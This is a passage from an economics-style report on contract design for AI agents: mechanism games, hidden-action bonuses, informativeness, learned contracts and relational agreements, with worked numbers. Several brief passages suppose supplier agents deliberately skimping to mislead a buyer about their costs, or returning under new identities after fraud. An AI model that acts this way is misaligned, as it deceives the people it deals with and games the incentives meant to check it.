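Common knowledge requires more than both parties being nearly sure. In the 2012 paper, Aghion and colleagues replace common knowledge with private signals of quality that are almost always right. In one version, when the two signals differ, the buyer's is almost certain to be correct. If high and low quality are equally likely and the noise term in their formula is 1%, the signals differ about one time in a hundred. When the buyer's signal is then low and the seller's is high, the good has a 99.5% chance of being low quality.

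Suppose the buyer always tells the truth and the seller knows it. If the seller gets a high signal and the buyer says "low", the seller infers that the buyer's signal was low. Since the buyer's signals are better, the seller concludes that its own was wrong and does not challenge. But then a buyer with a high signal can also say "low", pay 10 for a good worth about 14, and gain about 4, whereas honesty would gain it nothing. Truthfulness therefore cannot be an equilibrium. The paper proves that even if the parties can randomise, no sequence of equilibria approaches truthful play as the noise shrinks to zero.

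Aghion and colleagues also find an equilibrium in which the buyer says "low" whatever its signal. This version uses different noise, so that when the two parties' signals disagree, the low one is nearly always right. The seller expects the buyer to take a challenge as a sign that the good is poor and refuse the offer at 6, so it does not challenge. It gets 10 for a good worth 14, however small the noise.

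Other staged games have the same weakness. A rule for choosing outcomes is Maskin monotonic if it keeps choosing an outcome whenever circumstances change without making anyone like that outcome less relative to the alternatives. A rule that sets a higher price for higher quality violates this condition. Buying at 10 is at least as attractive to the buyer when the good is worth 14 as when it is worth less, and the seller's preferences are the same in both cases, but the rule requires a higher price. The paper proves that whenever a staged game with finitely many moves and situations enforces a non-monotonic rule under common knowledge, some arbitrarily small doubt creates an equilibrium with the wrong outcome.

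This does not show that every small doubt is harmful. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, objects that the theorem allows for too many kinds of doubt. The paper considers only doubts consistent with each party knowing its own preferences better than others do, as is typically the case. The objection seems stronger against the equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low" than against the failure of truth-telling, because in the latter the buyer already has a much better signal than the seller of what the good is worth to the buyer.

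If the game is this fragile, ownership matters again. Aghion and colleagues argue that when the parties have different information about the good's value, giving the seller an outside option makes the result more efficient, and that having such an option can be seen as owning an asset.

### What people do in these games

In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018), Aghion, Fehr and colleagues had 348 students in Melbourne play a version of the game. The good was worth 70 or 20, and the price was half the value the buyer announced, so honest trade split the gains evenly. Sellers could challenge either announcement. A challenge cost the buyer 25, and the computer then offered the buyer the good for 25 after an announcement of 20, or for 75 after an announcement of 70. If the buyer refused, the good was destroyed and the seller also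 paid 25.

The computer signalled the good's value to each player by showing them a ball from a container. In the treatment without noise, the balls were all red if the good was worth 70 and all blue if it was worth 20. In the noisy treatments, one or two balls in twenty had the wrong colour, which made the signal 95% or 90% accurate.

| | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers with a high signal who announced 20 | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
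| Sellers with a high signal who challenged an announcement of 20 | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Sellers with a low signal who challenged an announcement of 20 | 4.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% |

Without noise, the later stages went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged nearly every lie, and over 90% of the buyers they caught accepted the counter-offer. This should have taught buyers that lying does not pay, but in the last four rounds they still lied after about a quarter of high signals.

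Many of these buyers feared that sellers would challenge them for telling the truth. An honest buyer who was challenged lost at least 25, while one who lied, got caught and bought the good for 25 still made 20. In a follow-up with 90 people, the researchers paid buyers for accurate estimates of how often sellers would challenge. On average, buyers thought sellers would challenge an honest announcement of 70 in 30.4% of cases, but the actual rate was 9.1%. They thought sellers would challenge a lie in 58.7% of cases, but the actual rate was 85.0%.

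An honest buyer makes 35 if unchallenged and loses 25 if challenged, while a liar makes 60 if unchallenged and 20 if challenged. By a rough calculation, honesty was worth about 29.5 and lying 26 at the actual average challenge rates. At the average rates buyers expected, honesty was worth about 17 and lying about 37. Buyers who thought lying would earn them more made 72.7% of the truthful announcements, so much of the honesty came from the students themselves rather than the game's incentives.

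When the rules no longer let sellers challenge an announcement of 70, lying in the second half of the sessions fell to 7.1% without noise and 27.0% with 10% noise. This simpler game works only in restricted settings, such as when the fact at issue affects just one party's preferences, as in the adaptation contract above.

In a separate test with only 1% noise, buyers lied about as often as with 5%. The results fit the theory less closely than they seem to, because for purely selfish players, the equilibrium the researchers focus on has no lying buyers even at 5% or 10% noise. It predicts misbehaviour by sellers, who sometimes challenge a low announcement even though their own signal is low. The researchers add a taste for retaliation to the model so that it predicts lying buyers.

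Fehr and colleagues focused on retaliation in their 2014 experiments, which tested the procedure on the hold-up problem. Sellers chose how much costly effort to put into a good, both parties saw its value, and the buyer then announced a value that the seller could challenge. In theory, sellers should have worked hard and buyers should have told the truth. Instead, buyers tended to understate the value slightly, and sellers mostly did not challenge them, with good reason. When sellers did challenge, buyers refused 80% of the counter-offers, which left both parties with large fines and no trade, even though a buyer caught in a small lie would have made more money by accepting.

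Random mistakes can't explain such a high rate of refusal, because they would also have led buyers to accept offers that they should have refused. Buyers who returned unkindness more readily, according to a questionnaire they had filled in two weeks earlier, told more small lies. Most pairs opted out of the procedure when they could. Giving buyers a stronger incentive for honesty reduced small lies, but only 35% of pairs kept the procedure. With a much smaller fine, 36% kept it, and buyers still refused 65% of the counter-offers that followed small lies.

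More encouragingly, the later journal article, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021), reports that a redesigned procedure achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. According to its *Online Appendix* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021), the new rules make sellers feel wronged in exactly the cases where they ought to challenge, so their resentment helps the procedure work.

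The appendix also derives how vindictive a buyer must be to break the original game. The threshold is what refusing costs the buyer divided by what it costs the seller. In the adaptation contract, refusing costs the buyer 16 − 8 = 8 and the supplier 18, because the supplier pays 5 instead of receiving 13. A buyer will therefore refuse if it would give up more than 44 cents to take a dollar from the supplier. The threshold is about 6 cents in the textbook game, with values of 14 and 10, and 60 cents in the Melbourne experiment, where the researchers deliberately made retaliation expensive. Estimates from the 2014 data, which Aghion and colleagues cite, suggest that people would give up between 17 and 46 cents. On those figures, the textbook game would fail with ordinary people, and the adaptation contract's threshold is near the top of the range.

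### Whether AI agents would play it better

All the players in these experiments were people, and the rates at which students lie or retaliate are weak evidence of how often AI agents would. AI agents could satisfy some of the premises better than people do, and others worse.

Common knowledge is easiest to reach when the fact concerns a file, because both agents can read the same data, compute the same hash and exchange the results. But the enforcer could often check the file too, and then would not need a game. The game is meant for facts such as whether the supplier's work suits the buyer's purposes. Two agents may well disagree about such facts, because they have different instructions and have seen different material. Two copies of the same model might agree more often, but each would still have to know what the other had been shown. If agents play as people do, agreement in 99 cases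 out of 100 may not be enough for the game to work.

A smart contract prevents renegotiation better than a court does, because the parties cannot agree to cancel the fines once they are locked in. Keeping the good from a buyer that has refused the counter-offer is harder. In the Melbourne game, the computer could destroy the good, but a supplier can send a digital report again at no cost, and both parties would gain from a private sale. Whether this ruins the test depends on how they would divide the gains. In the game, a buyer caught lying about a good worth 70 keeps 45 by accepting the counter-offer of 25. An even split in a private sale would give it only 35, so it would still accept. A buyer that expected to get more than 45 from a private sale would refuse.

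If an enforcer can hold the parties to a deadline, they can also use a simpler contract. The buyer gets an option to buy the adapted service for 12 before the deadline, with no sale afterwards. It uses the option only if the supplier has adapted. The supplier then makes a profit of 2, and neither party has to announce anything or risk a fine. Aghion and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar option contracts do well against one-sided hold-up, even when the parties can renegotiate. For a job like this, an option looks like a better first choice than a game of challenges.

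Fines are a practical problem because each party has to post a bond to cover them. In the game with values of 14 and 10, that bond would be 9, nearly the whole price of a low-quality good. The adaptation contract needs only 5 from each party, but an agent with a thousand such contracts open would have 5,000 tied up. The third party also collects both fines when a buyer refuses the counter-offer, so an arbitrator that kept them would profit from failed challenges. A program could destroy the money instead.

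Language models may retaliate as people do, because they learn from human writing. An agent that only maximises its payoff would never refuse a profitable offer out of spite. Language models may instead be too accommodating to challenge the other party at all. In the Minecraft experiment, Gizmo never questioned Glitch's "extra effort", although the models of 2023 are a poor guide to current ones.

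An owner could also deliberately program an agent to retaliate. Suppose the buyer in the game with values of 14 and 10 runs on published code that refuses every counter-offer. A seller that reads the code sees that it would get −2 from challenging a lie and 10 from accepting it, so it accepts, and the buyer gets a good worth 14 for 10. A person would need a reputation for spite to gain this advantage, but published code can prove in advance that the program will refuse.

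## Paying for results when the action is hidden

No game of challenges can reveal how carefully the supplier worked, because only the supplier knows. The buyer can still pay for results if the enforcer can tell a good report from a bad one. Suppose the enforcer can do this without error.

This is the standard hidden-action model, which Dütting and colleagues trace to work by Holmström in 1979 and by Grossman and Hart in 1983. The buyer, whom economists call the principal, offers a contract that sets a payment for each possible result. The supplier, whom they call the agent, then picks an action. The result depends partly on that action and partly on chance.

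Let the contract pay w for delivery and a bonus b if the report is good. To get careful work, it must satisfy two constraints:

- The supplier must prefer careful work to skimping: w + 0.9b − 20 ≥ w + 0.6b − 5.
- The supplier must prefer the contract to no contract: w + 0.9b − 20 ≥ 0.

The flat payment w drops out of the first constraint, which leaves 0.3b ≥ 15. The bonus must therefore be at least 50, which is the extra cost of care divided by the amount by which care raises the chance of a good result. Limited liability means that w cannot be negative, so the cheapest contract sets w to zero and pays 50 for a good report. The buyer pays 0.9 × 50 = 45 on average and keeps 45. The supplier makes a profit of 25, which is more than the second constraint requires.

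The buyer does better by offering a flat fee of 5 and accepting skimped work, which leaves it with 55. The job then creates 15 less value than it would with care. Care is worth its cost whenever a good report is worth more than 50, but this buyer would pay for it only if a good report were worth more than about 133.

A bond changes the buyer's choice. Suppose the supplier posts a bond of 25, gets it back plus a payment of 25 if the report is good, and forfeits it if the report is bad. The supplier still ends up 50 better off with a good report than with a bad one, so it still has reason to take care. The average payment is now 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 25 = 20, which just covers the cost of careful work, and the buyer keeps 70. The bond removes the loss of 15 even though the action is still hidden, so that loss came from hidden action together with limited liability.

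A smaller bond can be enough. With a bond of B, careful work costs the buyer 45 − B, and the buyer prefers this to the flat fee once B is above 10. The supplier also gains by offering a bond, since it makes no profit on the flat fee but makes 14 under the contract it gets with a bond of 11. If the supplier set the terms, it could ask for 100 per good report and nothing otherwise. This would leave the buyer with zero, but it would give the supplier a full incentive to be careful, and the total would be 70 without a bond.

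### A supplier that dislikes risk

A careful supplier forfeits its bond on one job in ten through bad luck. So far this has not mattered, because the supplier cares only about its average payoff. Now suppose it counts every unit it loses on a job as two. Under the contract above, it gains 5 with probability 0.9 and loses 45 with probability 0.1. It counts the loss as 90, so it turns the job down.

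The cheapest contract that gets careful work from this supplier pays 27 for a good report and charges the supplier 11.50 for a bad one. It costs the buyer 23.15 on average, of which 3.15 compensates the supplier for risk. The buyer could remove the risk by paying a flat fee, but then the supplier would skimp. Hidden action therefore costs the buyer money here even with no cap on what the supplier can lose. The cost is modest in this example. The buyer would do better with skimped work only if the supplier weighed losses more than about eight times as heavily as gains.

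An agent trained to maximise its average reward has no such aversion, although its owner may. A supplier that does thousands of similar jobs also has less to fear from any one of them, because good and bad luck average out.

### Which signals belong in the contract

A contract can also depend on evidence other than the result. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, derived a necessary and sufficient condition for such evidence to improve on a contract based on the payoff alone. The condition is now known as the informativeness principle. Let a be the supplier's action, x the result and y a second signal. Then y adds nothing if and only if x is a sufficient statistic for the pair (x, y) with respect to a. In other words, once the result is known, the probability of each value of y is the same whatever the supplier did:

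P(y | x, a) = P(y | x).

If this fails, a contract that uses y can do better than one that ignores it. The signal does not have to be accurate or measure anything the buyer values.

Suppose two signals are available for the records job. The first is a statement from the company that hosts the supplier, showing whether the job ran for more than an hour. Assume that 60% of careful jobs and 40% of skimped ones run that long, whether the report turns out good or bad. The second is a rating from the buyer's customers, who see only the finished report. They give a high rating to 80% of good reports and 30% of bad ones, regardless of how the supplier worked. The supplier still has limited liability and posts no bond.

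| The bonus requires | Chance of earning it with care | Chance of earning it by skimping | Bonus needed | Average cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good report | 90% | 60% | 50 | 45 |
| A good report and a long run | 54% | 24% | 50 | 27 |
| A good report and a high rating | 72% | 48% | 62.50 | 45 |

The running time is a weak clue, but it cuts the cost of careful work from 45 to 27. The buyer now keeps 63, which beats the 55 it gets from skimped work. (The supplier must not be able to leave the machine idling for an hour at no cost, since that would make the signal worthless.)

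Adding the rating makes the bonus larger and rarer but leaves the average cost at 45. Although careful work earns a high rating 75% of the time and skimped work 60%, all of that difference comes through the quality of the report, which the enforcer already knows.

Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb state the principle using the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of the evidence after careful work divided by its probability after skimping. A good report alone has a ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Adding a long run to the good report raises the ratio to 2.25, but adding a high rating instead leaves it at 1.5.

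*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* reviews the principle's original setting, in which the buyer is risk-neutral and the supplier risk-averse. The original argument uses a shortcut, checking only whether the supplier would gain from small changes in effort. The principle can fail when that shortcut is invalid, although the paper finds that the exceptions depend on an exact coincidence between parameters.

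Limited liability can make an informative signal useless, even without a coincidence. Suppose a diagnostic runs only on bad reports, and finds signs of haste in half of those that come from skimped work and in none that come from careful work. A supplier without a bond already gets nothing for a bad report, so the contract has no way to use the result. If the supplier can post a bond, the diagnostic becomes valuable. The supplier that counts losses double would work carefully for a flat 20, less 45 whenever the diagnostic found haste. Because the diagnostic never finds haste in careful work, the supplier would never pay that penalty. The buyer would no longer have to compensate it for risk, and the average cost would fall from 23.15 to 20. A buyer can obtain a signal like this by paying for an audit.

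### Contracts over many steps

Most work that agents do for each other takes more than one step, and what happens at one step affects the next. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put a hidden-action problem into every state of a Markov decision process, the single-agent version of the Markov game described earlier. At each step:

1. The buyer sees the state and offers a contract, which lists a payment of zero or more for each possible outcome.
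2. The supplier sees the state and the contract and picks an action that the buyer cannot see.
3. The action leads to an outcome, with some randomness. The buyer pays what the contract lists for it, and the outcome determines the next state, again possibly at random.

Both sides care about their total payoff over all the steps, so a supplier might accept a poor deal now to reach a state in which it expects a better one. The buyer has to allow for this when it sets each payment.

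The paper's procedure for finding an equilibrium starts from arbitrary contracts, such as ones that never pay anything. It computes the supplier's best response, then the buyer's best contracts against that response, and repeats. It finds the equilibrium choices for the last step first, because no later step affects them, then those for the step before, and so on. In a problem with T steps, it therefore reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. If the problem has no fixed end, the procedure may never converge.

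For problems too large to solve exactly, the researchers use Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. The buyer learns which action it most wants the supplier to take in each state. A linear program then finds the cheapest payments that make that action the supplier's best choice. For a single records job, the linear program would return the bonus of 50.

Small errors in these estimates can be expensive. If the buyer offers 49 instead of 50, the supplier skimps, and the buyer is left with 60 − 0.6 × 49 = 30.60 instead of 45. Ivanov and colleagues suggest insuring against this by raising the payments slightly, which they call nudging, and they bound how much the buyer can lose when doing so. The bound gets worse as the outcomes of different actions become harder to tell apart. In the records job, giving the supplier a margin of 1 in favour of care costs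 the buyer 3 on average. The margin also protects against a supplier that optimises imperfectly, a problem that *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) studies in the one-step case.

The researchers tested the hidden-action version on projects structured as binary trees, each with 1,023 states. In each state, the supplier chose between a free action that led to a worthless outcome 90% of the time and a costly one that led to a valuable outcome 90% of the time. They trained the buyer five times on each of three trees, then paired it with a supplier that always chose what was best for itself. The buyer's total was about 2% below the optimum, although it aimed for the right action in only about 90% of the states. The mistakes were probably in states that rarely came up or where the choice made little difference.

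They also used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so the players earn the most in total by leaving each other's coins alone, but selfish learners take both. The principal is an outsider that tries to maximise the players' total reward while paying them as little as possible. On a 7 × 7 grid, it achieved the best joint result by paying out just over 30% of the players' combined reward. Paying a fixed share of rewards, on the same budget, did much worse. On a 3 × 3 grid, the method did not beat the fixed share, because newly trained players found ways to do 5% to 10% better than the principal had planned for. Raising the payments by 10% of the combined reward fixed this.

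However, the Coin Game results provide little evidence about hidden actions, because payments in that experiment depend directly on what both players do. The evidence for the hidden-action method comes from the trees, which are small and simple by design. The training also gives the buyer access to the supplier's own estimates of what each action is worth. A supplier with a different owner would have good reason to keep these private, because they reveal the lowest payment it would accept. But the method does learn when to pay, whereas Christoffersen and colleagues had to write the condition into each contract by hand.

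### Promises about later contracts

A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out promises that the buyer would later prefer to break, and some of those promises are useful. Suppose the buyer has two records jobs for the same supplier, which has no bond. If it chooses each contract when the job comes up, it offers 5 both times and keeps 110. Suppose instead that it commits in advance to this plan:

- The first job pays 25 for a good report and nothing for a bad one.
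- After a good first report, the second job pays 50 for another good one. This contract is worth 25 to the supplier.
- After a bad first report, the second job pays the flat 5, which is worth nothing to the supplier beyond its costs.

A good first report is now worth 50 to the supplier, 25 in cash and 25 from the prospect of a better second contract, so the supplier works carefully. The buyer keeps 113.50 on average. But after a good first report, the buyer would gain 10 by switching to the flat fee, so the plan needs an enforcer that can prevent the switch.

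*Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi et al., 2024) studies contracts of this kind, in which payments can depend on the whole history. A contract policy that depends only on the current step and state can leave the buyer worse off, and finding the best such policy is computationally intractable (NP-hard), even approximately. A nearly optimal policy that uses the history is easier to compute. It can summarize the relevant history in one number, the future profit promised to the supplier.

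Ivanov and colleagues give reasons to avoid such commitments. The buyer can end up punishing a supplier for bad luck, and a supplier that is still learning will make mistakes that trigger the punishment, which hurts both sides. In their two-step example, the buyer gains only 4% from being able to commit.

### Learning what to pay

The buyer in the records job knew that care costs 20 and succeeds 90% of the time. A buyer new to the market would have to learn this by offering contracts and observing the results. In *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measure the cost of this learning by regret, which is how much less the buyer earns over T rounds than it would have earned with the best contract. A round may have several steps, and a far-sighted supplier plans across all of them.

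| What the contract can pay for | Does the supplier plan ahead? | Does the buyer know the supplier's costs? | Regret grows like |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action itself | No | No | T^(1/2) |
| The outcome only | No | No | T^(2/3) |
| The outcome only | No | Yes | T^(1/2) |
| The outcome only | Yes | Yes | T^(1/2) |

All four rates grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but at different speeds. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, a million rounds produce 1,000 units of regret at the rate T^(1/2) and 10,000 at T^(2/3). To cut the average loss tenfold, the buyer needs 100 times as many rounds at the first rate and 1,000 times as many at the second.

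Hidden actions slow learning because the buyer has to know about actions it does not want. The bonus of 50 depends on how often careful and skimped work each succeed, and the simplest way to learn the rate for skimped work is to pay for a lot of it. The algorithm behind the T^(2/3) rate does this, trying every action for a while before it commits to a contract. If the buyer knows the supplier's costs, it can instead adjust its offers to find where the supplier switches between actions, which reveals the difference between them more cheaply.

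These guarantees assume that the supplier knows its environment and responds to each contract as if it would never deal with the buyer again. A supplier that expected to return might deliberately skimp at a bonus of 50, to make the buyer think care costs more than it does. The guarantees also assume that, for each action, some set of outcomes is more likely under that action than under any other, by at least a fixed margin. The constants can also be enormous. For one of the two algorithms for far-sighted suppliers, the bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the constant behind it were 0.3, ten steps would multiply that part of the bound by about 50,000. The other algorithm avoids this factor but is not guaranteed to run in a reasonable time.

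The most important assumption is that the buyer sees the supplier's action after paying. Wu and colleagues justify this with the example of a platform that asks its creators how long they spent on their work. The creators have no reason to lie, because the answer does not affect their pay. But a supplier that expects more business does, because its answer would affect the next offer. In this report's terms, the action is observable but not verifiable, and the regret bounds do not cover a buyer that never learns what the supplier did. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a buyer could repeat a contract until the outcomes made the action clear, but they leave the exact cost to future work.

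### When the state is hidden too

In these models, only the action is hidden. The buyer and the supplier both see the state at every step and the outcome that determines the payment. In the records job, this means they agree on the condition of the data before each batch and on whether each report is good.

As with misread actions, a larger payment can make up for occasional errors in reading the outcome. If the enforcer misreads one report in ten, a careful supplier gets a "good" verdict 82% of the time and a skimping one 58%. The bonus then has to rise from 50 to 62.50, and the average payment for careful work rises from 45 to 51.25.

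A hidden state is harder to deal with. Suppose that errors left in the first batch make the second batch harder to check. A supplier that secretly skimped on the first batch knows that the second will be hard, but a buyer that expected careful work thinks it will be easy and may set a bonus too small to get careful work on it. To discourage skimping at the start, the buyer therefore has to work out what the supplier would later do with knowledge that the buyer lacks, and the possibilities multiply with more steps. Wu and colleagues note that planning is known to be intractable when either side sees only part of the state, and they leave the problem open. Ivanov and colleagues think their method could extend to such cases but do not test this.

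Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2024), each of several suppliers sees only part of the environment, but the principal still observes every supplier's individual outcome. This removes much of the difficulty of paying a team, where the principal may see only the members' joint output. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) gives the buyer and supplier different beliefs about how actions change the state. The buyer must infer the supplier's beliefs before it can tell which contract will work, because a supplier that wrongly thinks care makes no difference will not respond to a bonus of 50.

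## Agreements kept up by repeated dealing

A buyer can also promise a bonus that no enforcer would make it pay. Suppose the buyer and the supplier both see whether the supplier worked carefully, but neither can prove it. They agree on a flat fee of 5 for delivery, which an enforcer would make the buyer pay, and the buyer promises another 15 for careful work. On a single job the promise is worthless, because the buyer would keep the 15 and the supplier, expecting this, would work carelessly. If the two expect to deal again, a buyer that keeps the 15 risks getting careless work on every later job.

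This is a relational agreement added to an enforceable one. Watson (2021) writes in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* that almost all contracts combine outside enforcement with self-enforcement.

### How large a promise can be

Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, studies what parties can promise each other when only the value of the relationship backs the promise. For a bonus b, his condition comes to

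b ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (V − A).

V is the total value per job under the agreement, and A is the total value per job from what the parties would do without it. The discount factor δ has the same role as γ in the Markov games above, so δ/(1 − δ) is the present value of receiving 1 on every later job. The left side is the buyer's gain from breaking its promise, and the right side is the total value that could be lost as a result.

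With the bonus of 15, careful work leaves the buyer 70 and the supplier nothing beyond its costs. If a broken promise ends all trade, the buyer loses 70 on each later job. The condition becomes 15 ≤ 70δ/(1 − δ), which holds once δ reaches 15/85, or about 0.18. But after breaking the promise, the buyer could still offer the flat fee of 5 and keep 55 from skimped work. It would then lose only 15 per job, so δ must be at least 15/30 = 0.5.

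Agents that do many jobs a day lose almost nothing by waiting for the next one, so δ is roughly the probability that there will be another job. A threshold of 0.5 then means an even chance of another job. If both agents know which job is the last, the agreement fails. The buyer will withhold the final bonus, so the supplier skimps on the final job, which leaves the buyer no reason to pay the bonus on the job before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier job, back to the first.

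The threat to go back to the flat fee may also fail to deter the buyer from withholding a bonus. Both parties together would still gain from careful work afterwards, so they may agree to start afresh, and a buyer that expects this will withhold. One remedy is to resume careful work on terms that give the supplier all the gain, with a fee of 35 for delivery and no bonus. The buyer then keeps 90 − 35 = 55, the same as under the flat fee, so the punishment is as severe as before while the job still creates 70. The supplier could save 15 by skimping but would lose 15 on every later job, so it too stays honest if δ is at least 0.5.

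### When better proof makes things worse

The gap between 0.18 and 0.5 comes entirely from the buyer's fallback. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) concludes from this effect that a good enough provable contract can make every unprovable one unworkable, including ones that would have given the best possible result.

Suppose a new program can confirm that the supplier ran a fixed list of checks, and a contract for the list leaves the buyer 62. Assume that the list does not help a supplier that works carefully in its own way. The buyer now loses only 70 − 62 = 8 per job if it breaks its promise, so the required δ rises to 15/23, or about 0.65. A pair with a δ of 0.6 could sustain the bonus before but cannot now. They fall back on the list, so the new program leaves them 8 per job worse off. Both would like to rule out the list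 in advance, but once the buyer had broken its promise, they would have every reason to use it.

The effect reverses if the buyer would lose money by using the provable contract on its own. Suppose preparing the data costs the buyer 60 per job. The buyer would then lose 5 on flat-fee work and gain 10 on careful work, so the fallback is no trade and the required δ is 15/25 = 0.6. If a provable measure adds 4 to the value of both arrangements, flat-fee work still loses money, but the value of careful work rises to 14 and the required δ falls to 0.52.

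Both effects appear in a worked example in the working-paper version, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993). In the example, the provable measure reflects the worker's real contribution well on some days and badly on others, and its variance measures how erratic it is. At an interest rate of 8% per period, the firm cannot credibly promise any discretionary bonus while the variance is below 12/13. As the measure gets worse beyond that point, the largest credible bonus grows until the variance reaches 19/6, where a contract based on the provable measure alone stops being profitable. By the paper's formula, the bonus at this peak is about 74% of the size that would produce ideal effort. If the measure gets worse still, the largest credible bonus shrinks.

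So an operator that gives its agents a new audit tool should ask what the agents were already doing on trust. If the tool covers nearly everything, losing the informal agreement hardly matters. The difficult case is a tool that is good enough for the agents to rely on alone but produces clearly worse results than the informal agreement did.

### Punishing bad luck

Now suppose that the parties see only whether the report is good, and still can't prove it. The bonus has to be 50, for the reasons given under hidden action, and the gain over the flat fee is still 15 per job. The condition is 50 ≤ 15δ/(1 − δ), so δ must be at least 50/65, or about 0.77. The supplier also has to pay the buyer 25 before each job, because otherwise the buyer would keep only 45 and would prefer skimped work.

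Levin shows that two levels of pay are enough when effort is hidden. The value of continuing the relationship limits the gap between the highest and lowest payments, so the parties do best when every payment is one or the other.

When parties cannot pay each other, they have to punish by withdrawing cooperation. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed a cartel in this position. Its members agree to restrict output, but each sees only the market price. A low price may mean that someone has cheated or that demand is weak. The firms therefore cooperate until the price falls below a set level, compete for several periods, and then cooperate again. In equilibrium nobody cheats, but price wars still occur because weak demand can push the price below that level.

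The records job can work like this too. Suppose the buyer pays a fee of 35, but any bad report suspends this arrangement and returns the fee to a flat 5 for a fixed number of jobs. Skimping saves the supplier 15 and raises the chance of a suspension from 0.1 to 0.4. At a δ of 0.95, the suspension has to last six jobs to deter skimping. Below a δ of 0.83, even a permanent suspension is too weak. A careful supplier still produces one bad report in ten, so on average ten careful jobs are followed by six skimped ones. This lowers the average value created from 70 to about 64, a loss of more than a third of the gain from cooperating.

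During the suspension, both sides know that the supplier was almost certainly careful. But if the buyer excused the supplier for that reason, the supplier would soon start skimping on the work. When the parties can pay each other, the bonus is clearly better because it transfers value between them instead of destroying it, and it requires less patience.

A longer record also helps to tell bad luck from skimping. Out of 50 careful reports, 12 or more will be bad about 0.3% of the time. Out of 50 skimped ones, fewer than 12 will be bad about 0.6% of the time. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) builds strategies on such tests for a related problem, in which players agree to randomise in certain proportions but see only the resulting moves. It finds that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that leaves each of them at least as well off as it could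 guarantee itself. The result relies on a looser notion of equilibrium, which ignores histories that become vanishingly rare. This looseness matters when the other side is strategic. A supplier that skimps on only ten of the 50 jobs saves 150 and will still have fewer than 12 bad reports more than nine times in ten.

### When each party sees something different

So far, the buyer and the supplier have seen the same results. Suppose instead that only the buyer learns, when it uses the records, whether a report was good. The buyer can then save 50 by calling a good report bad, and the supplier can't tell.

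Suspensions are also harder to sustain when each side's evidence is private. If the supplier is always careful, a bad report is bad luck, and the buyer has no reason to start a costly suspension over something the supplier doesn't know about. But if the buyer never suspends, the supplier will skimp. When a bad report is common knowledge, it makes sense for both sides to stop cooperating because each expects the other to stop. Private evidence doesn't create that shared expectation.

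Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, address this problem by letting the players communicate. Their leading example is secret price cutting, in which a firm cannot see its rivals' prices and can judge them only from its own sales. They construct equilibria in which players voluntarily announce what they observed, and prove that sufficiently patient players can then cooperate. Compte proved a similar result in the same year.

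It is hard to make the announcements honest, and the usual method is to ensure that nobody gains from their own report. A simple version for the records job uses a program that can destroy money. The buyer pays a flat 25. The supplier posts a bond of 50, which it gets back if the buyer reports "good" and which the program destroys if the buyer reports "bad". A careful supplier loses 5 of its bond on average and a skimping one loses 20, and the difference of 15 exactly offsets what the supplier saves by skimping. The buyer gets none of the bond either way, so it has no reason to lie.

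Keeping the agent honest costs an average of 5 per job here, because nobody receives the destroyed bond. If the buyer reports only after every second job, and the program destroys the bond only when both jobs were reported as bad, the average loss halves to 2.50 per job, but the bond has to be 500. A buyer that loses nothing by making a false report can also demand money not to make one, which may be the more serious objection in a market of strangers.

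### What lasts when the agent is a program

Relational agreements need a party that persists and remembers past dealings. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models this requirement for personal AI agents. In the model, an agent's effective discount factor, δ, depends on how far its identity and memory carry over from one task to the next, and replacing the agent with a fresh instance sets δ to zero. The model also implies that stronger verification and larger bonuses reduce the patience needed for high effort. The evidence on persistence comes from a simulation with the agent's response to incentives built in, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

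Zero looks too low for many real cases. If every copy of the supplier works for an owner who collects all the fees, and each copy does what is best for that owner, the relevant patience is the owner's. Replacing one copy with another then matters no more than a change of staff at a shop. This does not apply to an instance that cares only about its own payoff, because it has no future payoff to protect.

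An agreement can be designed to work with short-lived suppliers. Baker and colleagues note in the working paper that their single worker could equally be an endless series of workers who each last one period, as long as each learns what happened before. This works because the firm, which makes the promise, lasts. A long-lived buyer can likewise promise a bonus of 15 to a series of disposable suppliers. A fee of 35 with no bonus depends instead on the supplier caring about later jobs, so disposable suppliers would break that agreement.

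Each new instance of an agent has to get the history of past dealings from a stored record, and whoever keeps that record can edit it. A supplier with no record that the buyer withheld the bonus will work carefully for that buyer again.

Easily obtained new identities are a worse threat. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes an operator that builds a good reputation, uses it to commit one large fraud and returns under another name. At a fee of 35, a supplier that skimps saves 15, and if buyers trust newcomers at once, it loses nothing by being caught. Buyers can respond by making newcomers do their first jobs for the flat fee. If δ is 0.9 and buyers always notice skimping, two such jobs are enough to make skimping and then changing names unprofitable. Every honest newcomer has to do these jobs too, which wastes 30. An entry charge of 17 per name would be an equally good deterrent and wouldn't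 spoil any work, provided someone can collect it.

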